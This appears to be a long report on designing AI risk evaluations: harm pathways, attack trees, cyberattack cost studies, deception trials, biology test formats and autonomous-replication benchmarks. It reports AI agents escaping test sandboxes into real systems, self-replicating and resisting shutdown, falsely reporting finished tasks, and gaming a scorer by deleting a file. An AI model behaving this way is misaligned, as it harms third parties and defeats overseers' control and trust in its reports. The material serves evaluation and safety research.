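Suppose the firm in the invoice example gives an AI agent authority to approve and pay invoices. Human fraudsters might spend weeks winning an employee's trust, but the agent could redirect a payment on its first day. To test for this risk, evaluators could give the agent the same payment powers in a simulation, put it under pressure, and check whether it breaks the rules. A test of persuasive writing would reveal little about the risk.

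Anthropic's threat model for this kind of harm has three conditions: people rely heavily on the AI system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can both pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. The first two depend on where people use the system, so the same model can meet all three conditions in one workplace but not in another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low by examining first how well the models can act covertly, then how likely they are to be misaligned, and finally whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

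To measure propensity, testers also need the version of the model that people will use, with its normal permissions. Training a model not to refuse helps testers find out what it could do for a criminal, but this training may change how the model behaves when nobody asks it to do harm.

Uplift is also less useful here, because no human attacker is receiving help. An assessor could instead compare the AI system with an employee who has the same permissions, or with an earlier model. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with previous models and found its covert abilities somewhat stronger, but judged that they did not raise the risk above the level in its August assessment.

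A system may be able to obtain more access than its developers intend to give it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Earlier that month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An actor profile that listed only the permissions the testers meant to grant would have left out the access that made these break-ins possible.

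## At which steps could AI make a difference?

Once designers have chosen an actor, they can work out which steps of the harm pathway to test. An AI system that helps with only one of five steps may change the outcome far more than a system that helps with four.

Suppose the two invoice fraudsters, working without AI, have a 0.9 chance of choosing a suitable firm, 0.8 of gathering enough information, 0.1 of winning an employee's trust, 0.7 of redirecting a payment, and 0.5 of moving the money before a bank freezes it. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The fraud needs all five steps, so an attempt's chance of success is their product:

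0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0252

That is about one in forty. If a model raises the third figure from 0.1 to 0.3, the total triples to 0.0756. If it instead perfects the choice of firm, raising the first figure from 0.9 to 1.0, the total rises only to 0.028. If a model perfected every step except the third, the fraudsters would still have only a one-in-ten chance of success.

Improving a step with success rate p can multiply the pathway's overall success rate by at most 1/p. The limit is 10 for winning trust, 2 for moving the money and about 1.1 for choosing the firm. The step with the lowest success rate is therefore the bottleneck when a pathway requires every step. The calculation is harder if success at one step depends on how well the attackers carried out an earlier one.

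### Hard steps and costly steps

AI can help attackers at a step where they often fail. It can also help at a step where they nearly always succeed, if that step takes up much of their time or money. Suppose each attempt at the fraud takes 30 hours, 20 of them spent gathering information. With 1,200 hours a year, the fraudsters can make 40 attempts and expect about one success (40 × 0.0252 = 1.008). If a model cuts the time spent gathering information to two hours, each attempt takes 12 hours. The fraudsters can then make 100 attempts and expect about 2.5 successes, even though the model doesn't help with the step at which they usually fail.

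An assessor can combine these effects in one formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

If each successful fraud brings in £50,000, the faster research raises the expected annual loss from about £50,000 to £126,000. If the model also finds firms whose invoices are twice as large, the loss rises to £252,000, about five times the original. A test of the model's ability to win trust would not detect this increase.

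For some harms, even one success would be a catastrophe, so the assessor needs to know the probability of at least one success. With success rate P and N independent attempts, this is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. In the fraud example, the probability rises from 64% with 40 attempts to 92% with 100.

How hard or costly a step is doesn't determine whether AI can ease it. Moving stolen money may depend on finding people willing to lend their bank accounts, and a model might be little help with that. A model could be very good at choosing a firm, but the fraudsters hardly need the help. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for stages at which an attack would need AI assistance or gain a significant advantage from it.

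### Attack trees and attack stages

A list of steps leaves out the attacker's alternatives. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a way to include them. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, with the ways of achieving it branching out below. At an "and" branch the attacker must do everything listed, while at an "or" branch any one item is enough. The lowest items are actions that the analyst does not break down further.

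In the invoice fraud, the five steps form an "and" branch. The third step divides into an "or" branch, because the fraudsters could win the employee's trust under an invented identity or write from the real supplier's email account, which the employee already trusts. If they have a 0.1 chance with the invented identity and a 0.05 chance of taking over the account, they will use the invented identity, so the step's probability is 0.1.

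The analyst can fill in the rest of the tree from the bottom up. At an "and" branch, the analyst multiplies the probabilities and adds the costs. At an "or" branch, the attacker takes the most likely or the cheapest option, and these may differ. A patent Schneier filed in 1996 covers trees with either kind of figure, as well as trees that only mark each action as feasible or infeasible.

The best branch also depends on who is attacking, so Amenaza's *A Step by Step Guide to Attack Tree-based Risk Analysis* tells analysts to examine the same tree once for each type of adversary.

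Cybersecurity specialists also use standard lists of stages, which save them from drawing a new tree for every attack. The cyber kill chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven:

- reconnaissance, or studying the target
- weaponization, or preparing the malicious software
- delivery of that software to the target
- exploitation of a flaw to run it
- installation, which gives the attacker a lasting presence
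- command and control of the compromised machines
- actions on objectives, such as stealing or destroying data

MITRE ATT&CK, a database maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed than the kill chain. It lists techniques that real attackers have used and groups them under 14 tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access. The kill chain resembles an "and" branch, while the techniques under each ATT&CK tactic resemble an "or" branch. Neither scheme includes success rates or costs, so assessors must find those elsewhere.

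### Estimating the cost of past attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They proposed tracking the cost of a representative "basket" of attacks, much as economists track inflation.

To choose the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and involving more than 20 countries. They also used a public database of major incidents and reports from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. They settled on seven types of attack:

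- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker

They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion keeps the work manageable, but it means the basket partly reflects what the team already expected AI to be good at.

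The team drew up an initial list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's data and checked it with a survey. They chose 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what it would take for a Google cyber expert of median skill, working without AI, to repeat each attack.

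For every stage, the experts gave a range for the days of work and the direct expenses, and rated their confidence. Two experts assessed seven of the attacks and one assessed the other six. The experts then saw a colleague's estimates or feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

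| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

This definition picks out steps that take a large share of the effort, which may not be the steps where attempts often fail. If winning trust took two of the fraudsters' 30 hours, it would be below the 10% line even though nine attempts in ten fail there. Which steps cross the line also depends on how finely analysts divide an attack. If all seven stages took equal effort, each would take 14% and count as a bottleneck. If analysts split weaponization into four equal parts, each would average 9%, which is below the line.

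Relying on past cases introduces another bias, because all 13 attacks got far enough to become famous. The sample omits attackers who gave up early, whose failures would have been the best evidence of which stages are hard. The experts also received detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done. Someone repeating a known attack avoids the original attackers' dead ends, so the estimates may be too low for the stages that required the most invention.

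The estimates also depend on which experts were asked. All ten worked for one company and were pricing the labour of a colleague who could complete every stage. A novice with the same budget might never get past a stage that the experts considered cheap. A single case can also skew the average of a small sample. The average cost of actions on objectives was $525,000, but it drops to $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

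### Fifty tests of the costly stages

After identifying the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 unpublished hacking exercises from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Because the exercises were unpublished, a model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. In some exercises, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it had to avoid detection or pursue a broader goal across a simulated network. To succeed, the model had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag within 30 turns, with one command per turn.

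The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 exercises: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for staying hidden, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in wording commands, which ruined long sequences. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies or repeat slight variations of a failed attempt. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

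The high score for staying hidden was useful because few earlier tests had measured this ability. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) notes that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion and keeping long-term access to a compromised system. An assessor starting from the available tests, which concentrated on exploiting flaws, would have measured the model mainly where it was weakest.

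The framework was supposed to end with a score for how much a model lowers the cost of an attack, but Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a chart of potential savings. A model that solves 40% of the exercises for a stage does not necessarily make that stage 40% cheaper, because it might solve only the parts that take an expert ten minutes.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a step towards closing this gap. For each past attack, the company asked one or two experts to estimate the cost of every stage and the proportion of that stage that AI could foreseeably automate. Multiplying the two gives roughly the possible saving. For example, if AI could automate half of a stage that accounts for 36% of an attack's cost, the attack would become up to 18% cheaper.

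Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one, but the test set-up changed after that, so some of the improvement over that model may not come from greater ability. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 new exercises that simulated whole attacks, and Google DeepMind judged it below the capability threshold.

Models have since improved further. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The 6% score for exploiting flaws is therefore a poor guide to current models. The experts' cost estimates should go out of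 date more slowly, since they describe what people can do without AI.

### What attackers hand over to AI

Records of misuse show what attackers have actually asked models to do. In a case from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, a criminal used Claude Code, a programming tool, to automate most of an extortion campaign, from reconnaissance to breaking into networks. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude also decided which data to steal and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom. Better-chosen ransoms can increase the harm from each successful attack without making break-ins more likely. Anthropic's report also includes fraud cases in which criminals used AI to profile victims, run romance scams and create false identities.

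*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined how common different uses were among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, matching 13,873 observed actions to the ATT&CK database. The most common use, found in 69% of the accounts, was building tools, mostly malware. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network.

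These proportions shifted between the first and second halves of the year. Tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking for accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%. The proportion of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic's risk score adds up points for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Investigators can therefore use the score to decide which cases deserve attention, but it cannot replace the success rates in the fraud calculation.

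The attacker with the highest score, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. GTG-1002 stood out because it built software that let Claude chain the stages together and decide what to do next with little human involvement. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination. An assessor who tested one technique at a time would have nowhere to record it, even though it greatly reduces the labour an attack requires.

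*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but AI agents carried out much of the work in between. Anthropic concluded that the danger came less from new exploits than from attackers' ability to work faster and more widely at every stage of the kill chain. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Detection used to force attackers to repeat the weaponization step, and the estimates for repeating a single attack may not include that recurring expense.

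Misuse records are hard to interpret as evidence of bottlenecks. The low figure for lateral movement could mean that attackers did not need help with it, that Claude was bad at it or refused, or that few attackers got inside a network. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and the September report deliberately presents the most notable cases. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other companies' services to avoid being watched.

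The expert survey and the misuse records agree on the importance of weaponization. The experts rated it the most expensive stage, and attackers most often asked Claude to build tools. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different biases. The survey covered famous attacks from before capable AI, while the records cover recent attackers of every skill level. But 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a programming tool, whose users are likely to ask for programs. Reconnaissance, the second most expensive stage in the survey, is easier to do with an ordinary chatbot or search engine, so these records may undercount it.

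### When the bottleneck moves

When one bottleneck is eased, another step becomes the bottleneck. If a model raised the fraudsters' chance of winning trust from 0.1 to 0.9, an attempt's chance of success would rise from 0.0252 to 0.2268, and moving the money, at 0.5, would become the weakest step. Perfecting this last step would then add 0.2268 to the chance of success, nine times the 0.0252 it would have added before. An assessor who had set it aside as unimportant would need to test it before the next model came out.

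Costs shift in a similar way. Suppose AI made weaponization free in an attack whose costs matched the averages in the table. The total cost would fall by a little over a third, and reconnaissance's share would rise from 19% to about 30%. Delivery's share would rise from 8% to 13%, making it a bottleneck by the 10% definition even though its own cost had not changed. In biology, hands-on laboratory skill may be the remaining obstacle once a model has supplied the knowledge.

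Attackers can also avoid a bottleneck by switching to another method. Suppose a new model is no better at winning trust under an invented identity, but raises the chance of taking over the supplier's email account from 0.05 to 0.4. The fraudsters will switch to taking over the account, and their overall chance of success will rise to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.1008, four times the original figure, even though a test of persuasion would find no difference between the two models.

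Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took a substitute route of this kind. Anthropic reports that one of them set up an automated system to search 1.8 million Android apps for login credentials left in the code. Most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for this person began with credentials from that search or from a second collection of stolen credentials. An attacker with a valid login may not need to find a new software flaw, however difficult that is. Another affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which multiplied the harm from a single breach.

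An assessment that tests only the hardest step on the usual route can therefore miss a large increase in risk. For each step that designers expect to hold attackers back, they can list other ways to achieve the same result and test the model on the most promising ones. They can then recalculate the tree with the new scores, since the attacker's best route may have changed.

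## How is a harm pathway turned into tasks for a model?

Designers who have found the bottleneck in a harm pathway still need a proxy task to put in front of the model. Gekker and colleagues work from the decision that the assessment will inform to a threshold for each critical ability. With the practical work of building a test added, the procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the scenario: the actor, the target, the period, and the decision that depends on the result.
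2. List the steps the actor has to complete.
3. Name the abilities each step needs.
4. Choose the abilities for which an AI system could make a real difference.
5. Write a safe proxy task for each of them.
6. Decide how to score the task and which human performance to compare it with.
7. Decide how much effort to spend on elicitation.
8. Write down what each possible result would imply, before running the test.

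Companies can easily leave the steps of a harm pathway vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, recommends that Meta identify the individual steps of its pathways more precisely. It suggests using event trees, which trace what could follow from a starting event, or fault trees, which work backwards from an outcome to its causes. In its framework at the time, Meta said that its scenarios covered an essential part of each pathway, and that it would develop more scenarios if a model enabled that part.

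How designers word an ability matters because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, tests of "malicious code creation", of writing malware, and of writing code that evades the three most common security products would give different results. They suggest prioritizing abilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work, or let attackers operate on a much larger scale. One way to find such abilities is to use Google DeepMind's estimates of what each stage of a cyberattack costs.

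### Winning trust without the fraud

Suppose a company has to decide whether its new model needs extra monitoring for fraud. The actors in its threat model are two invoice fraudsters with three months, £2,000 and no technical training. To win an employee's trust by email, they must keep up a false identity for weeks, answer awkward questions and judge when to ask for a favour. Each of these is a sub-capability, an ability that serves one part of the pathway and is narrow enough to test. The designers don't test whether the model can write polite business emails, because the fraudsters can already do that.

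For the proxy task, volunteers agree to join a study of working relationships, knowing that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. They spend two weeks as part-time accounts clerks at a made-up firm, where a supplier's new contact writes to them about routine orders. The contact eventually asks each clerk to change the supplier's delivery day in the firm's records without making the phone call that office rules require. Nobody loses anything, but the clerk has to trust the contact enough to break a rule, as the real employee would. If the request broke no rule, the task would mostly measure politeness. Afterwards, the researchers explain the deception and let participants withdraw their data.

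The contact succeeds if the clerk changes the record without phoning. Graders also note whether the clerk replied, accepted the contact's identity and raised doubts, because a pass or fail grade alone would not distinguish a clerk who nearly gave in from one who never answered. They also need to read the conversations, because a model can score well without showing the ability being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored an AI system on whether its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, submitted nothing and got a nearly perfect score. In the clerk study, a model could tell the clerk that the researchers wanted the record changed, which would work on a volunteer but not on a real employee.

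*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing at least three groups: people without the model, people with it, and the model alone. Suppose each group writes to 100 clerks. Using ordinary office tools and a search engine, pairs of volunteers playing the fraudsters succeed with 10 clerks. Pairs who also have the model succeed with 30, and the model alone succeeds with 25. The uplift ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is 3. Because the model does almost as well alone, real fraudsters could also make more attempts by leaving it to run many conversations at once.

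The actor profile gives a starting point for elicitation. These fraudsters could buy a ready-made tool that helps the model remember earlier emails, but they could not retrain the model. If the company expects to offer the model for a year, the testers should build a better tool than the fraudsters could buy today, because a tool that good may be on sale before the year ends.

The designers then decide what the results would imply. Suppose the company has promised extra monitoring if the model could double the number of successful frauds. Since the fraud needs all five steps, doubling the chance of winning trust is enough to double that number, so the threshold is an uplift ratio of 2.

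With 100 clerks per group, a measured ratio of 3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.8, so the true ratio could be below the threshold. The designers need to decide beforehand whether such a result counts as crossing it. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, which suggests adding the monitoring unless the trial rules out a doubling. This trial is too small to do that, because even if each group had succeeded with 10 clerks, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.3. Bringing the upper end below 2 would take about 150 clerks per group, and more if each pair wrote to several clerks, since one persuasive pair would then affect many results. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to register their plans confidentially with a national AI safety institute before collecting data, which would make it harder to move the threshold afterwards.

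The trial leaves out much of the real fraud:

| Left out of the trial | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Money and a job at stake | Too high, because volunteers have less reason to be careful |
| What the fraudsters learned about the firm earlier | Too low, because real messages would contain convincing details |
| Freedom to choose victims | Too low, because fraudsters can drop wary employees |
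| Monitoring by the AI company | Too high, because the company might ban a real fraudster |
| Fear of arrest | Too high, because volunteers can take risks that criminals would avoid |
| An ordinary working day | Unclear, because people in a study may be more alert or more obliging |

Omissions that affect every group in a similar way distort the uplift ratio less than they distort the success rates. Omitting the AI company's monitoring affects the groups differently, because monitoring would hinder only the fraudsters who use the model.

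*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial modelled on romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend people online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged text messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants, and the human partner persuaded 18%. The researchers screened participants for distress beforehand, reviewed the chats twice a day, and revealed the deception at the end.

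The AI agent's success depended partly on elicitation. An ordinary chatbot answers at once in long, flawless paragraphs, so Gressel and colleagues built software that paced the agent's replies and kept summaries of earlier days. People might have trusted the model much less if it had been tested without this software.

The human partners came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than practised scammers. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps. No group of humans worked with the AI, so the trial compares an AI agent with a person and does not measure uplift. An unaided human is also an outdated baseline for real scammers. The team asked 34 insiders at scam operations about AI, starting in late 2024, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

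### Autonomous replication

In 2024 METR published a threat model called rogue replication, in which the AI system is the actor. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The concern, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is that once an AI system can reliably copy itself to other people's computers, its developer can no longer stop it by shutting down servers.

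The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, turned autonomous replication into tasks. For AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, researchers used a modified fault tree. They began with successful replication, asked what it would require, and kept dividing the answers until each branch ended in something they could test. This produced four main abilities:

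- obtaining the model's weights
- getting a copy running on new computers
- obtaining money or computing power
- persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and avoiding human control

The last two correspond to acquiring resources and evading shutdown in METR's threat model. The first two make explicit that a copy needs weights and somewhere to run.

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. In some tasks, the agent opens an account with a simulated cloud provider or tries to pass a simple identity check. In others, it copies weights past security measures of varying strength, or sets up copies that must then do the same task. AISI ran everything in an isolated environment and simulated outside services where it could.

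AISI tested seven models. For the best of them, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it was above 50% in nine. A 7% success rate per attempt is enough to reach that threshold, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. The measure is more suitable for opening an account, where an agent can keep trying, than for stealing weights, where a failed attempt might alert the developer.

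The models handled websites and cryptocurrency payments well but failed the identity check completely. They also struggled to get past more realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability, because models sometimes stopped early, reported finishing tasks they had not begun, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to go on.

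AISI argues that a model that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that can perform them all would succeed in the real world. The first claim depends on the tree including every alternative route. For example, a model that cannot pass an identity check might find a person to do it, or a provider that does not require one. Passing 15 of 20 task families does not mean a model is three-quarters of the way to replication, because any of the five it fails could be a bottleneck.

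According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of the 20 evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Models still did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

Air and colleagues then tested a longer stretch of the pathway. An AI agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. Both copied the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, because they had no access to their own. In another experiment, a small Qwen model copied itself through three servers in succession in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

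This experiment shows that, at least under easy conditions, models can now install working copies of a model, which was hard for them in 2025. Each server had a single flaw and no further defences, and the agents did not have to earn money or hide, so the experiment left persistence largely untested.

Other tests examine propensity, which RepliBench was not designed to measure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down an agent's services to free up resources. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of computers.

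A different scenario calls for different tasks. METR has since studied whether AI agents could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the agents' motive to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. If an agent used the company's own computers, opening accounts and passing identity checks would matter much less.

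The consequences of a high score have also changed. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### Matching tests to stages in biology

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological safety tests divides the creation of a biological threat into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. The Forum notes similar divisions in work by OpenAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. It classifies tests by method and by whether they measure scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge or the ability to carry out work independently.

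The stages involve different kinds of work, so they suit different kinds of test:

| Format | What it measures | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model has the knowledge a stage requires | Every stage |
| Planning tasks | Whether it can turn knowledge into a complete, workable plan | Stages with many dependent steps, such as build |
| Agent tasks | Whether it can do the work itself | Stages done largely at a computer, such as design |
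| Human trials | Whether people get further with its help | Stages that need practical skill, such as build |

Nobody can run a realistic trial of the release stage, so evidence for it has to come from questions and written plans. The Amplify stage, which concerns increasing an attack's effects on society, may depend more on persuasion than on biology, so a test like the clerk study might suit it better than a science exam.

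AISI has used all four formats. Its question sets contain more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and models first beat the experts in biology in early 2024. In its planning tasks, models write laboratory instructions, which graders mark out of ten. A mark below five means an essential component is missing. AISI checked some instructions in a real laboratory, and models began producing workable ones in late 2024. In an agent task involving biological design, models learned to find the right data online, but in 2025 they still had trouble assembling it in the correct order.

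In one comparison with human participants, non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions of those who had only the internet. The success rate differed by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model, which is 2.7 times as high. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more did better. But more capable or motivated novices may have asked more questions, so a comparison with a group that had no model is better evidence of uplift.

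An assessment's result depends heavily on the format of its tasks. An assessor using only questions would have seen models overtake experts in early 2024, months before the models could write a workable plan in late 2024. It is also unclear whether any of these tests captures the real obstacles in biology.

### Choosing a format

The Frontier Model Forum also lists red-team exercises, in which people probe a model interactively, often by simulating an attack. The formats compare roughly as follows:

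| Format | Cost | Speed | Realism | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Low once written | Hours | Low | Sensitive questions and answers |
| Planning tasks | Moderate, because experts must check the grading | Days | Moderate | A good plan may itself be dangerous |
| Agent tasks | High to build, lower to repeat | Hours to days | High for computer work | The agent may escape the test environment |
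| Red-team exercises | High | Days to weeks | Varies with the experts | Findings may help attackers |
| Human trials | Highest | Months | Highest for practical work | Harm to participants, or teaching them dangerous skills |

Testers can use the quicker formats to decide whether to run a human trial. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a stage of the pathway, they have little reason to spend months on a trial. A high score is harder to interpret, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends human trials mainly when other tasks do not show how much a model would help different actors.

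Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from the results of past human trials. Researchers would fit an equation relating uplift to scores on cheap benchmarks, then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. This would help when developers release minor updates often. But with only a few trials to learn from, the equation could include very few benchmarks, and it might fail when a new model improved in a way that earlier ones had not.

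### Fine or coarse tasks?

Designers must also decide how finely to divide a pathway. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared RepliBench with another study of replication from 2025. They describe the two as complementary, since RepliBench tests many separate tasks and the other study tests a few integrated scenarios. RepliBench suggested that models could not yet replicate autonomously, but the other study suggested that they could, so Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "speculative".

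The two results conflict less than this rating implies. In the rival study, as Air and colleagues describe it, the agent already had access to the target computer, and an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts. RepliBench also covered steps such as obtaining money and passing identity checks. A model could be good at copying itself but unable to get hold of a computer.

Fine-grained tasks show where a model is weak, as RepliBench did with identity checks, but they can miss coordination failures. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the largest Qwen model took full control of the server in 64% of runs but completed the replication in only 19%. The biggest drop came when the agent that had broken in handed the job to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26% of runs. Separate tests of hacking and copying would not have included this handover.

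A coarse task includes the handover, but a single score for the whole task doesn't show how close a model came to completing it. One smaller Qwen model took control of the server in 36% of runs but never completed a replication, so it would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not break in at all. Its same-size successor took control in 81% of runs and completed a replication in 13%.

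Air and colleagues could see these differences because they recorded eight milestones in each run. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend checkpoints within tasks and a mixture of narrow and broad tests. Testers can also start a model partway through the pathway. A model that always fails to win the clerk's trust never reaches the final request, so testers could give it a conversation in which the clerk already trusts the contact and test the request alone.

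## If a model can do the parts, can it do the whole?

Testers who have scored a model on each step of a harm pathway still have to judge whether it could complete the whole pathway. Reasoning from the parts to the whole relies on four assumptions:

- The list of steps is complete, so the model needs no ability that nobody tested.
- The model can join the steps, carrying what it learns from one to the next and deciding what to do after each.
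- The success rates combine in a known way.
- The test conditions match the conditions of real use.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a pathway has ten steps and a model succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the attempt, the model completes the pathway with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it can retry each step once, it fails a step only when both tries fail (0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time), and its chance of completing the pathway rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. So a model with these step scores could fail at the whole pathway most of the time or complete it most of the time, depending on whether it can retry.

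The higher figure assumes that the model notices every failure, that failures do no lasting damage, and that a second try is as likely to work as the first. Dropping any one of these assumptions lowers it considerably:

| What happens at each step | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| One retry, under all three assumptions | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| One retry, but one failure in five sets off an alarm that ends the attack | 0.972 | 0.75 |
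| One retry, but the model notices only half its failures | 0.945 | 0.57 |
| One retry, but only 30% of second tries succeed | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The last row may be the most realistic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites figures from METR's repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent, so a model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again.

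Correlation between steps can make a model more likely to complete the whole pathway. Suppose a pathway has ten steps, and half of all targets are so weak that the model never fails a step, while at the other half it succeeds at each step 80% of the time. Its average step score is still 90%, but it completes the pathway 55% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if the steps were independent. An attacker who could recognise the weak targets and chose only those would succeed every time.

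A human accomplice can change the answer even more. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of nine steps and 10% of the time at the tenth, it completes the pathway about 4% of the time. If a person takes over the tenth step and succeeds 90% of the time, the pathway is completed about 35% of the time. The weak step therefore protects people much better against an AI system acting alone than against a criminal who has the missing skill.

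### Attacks on simulated networks

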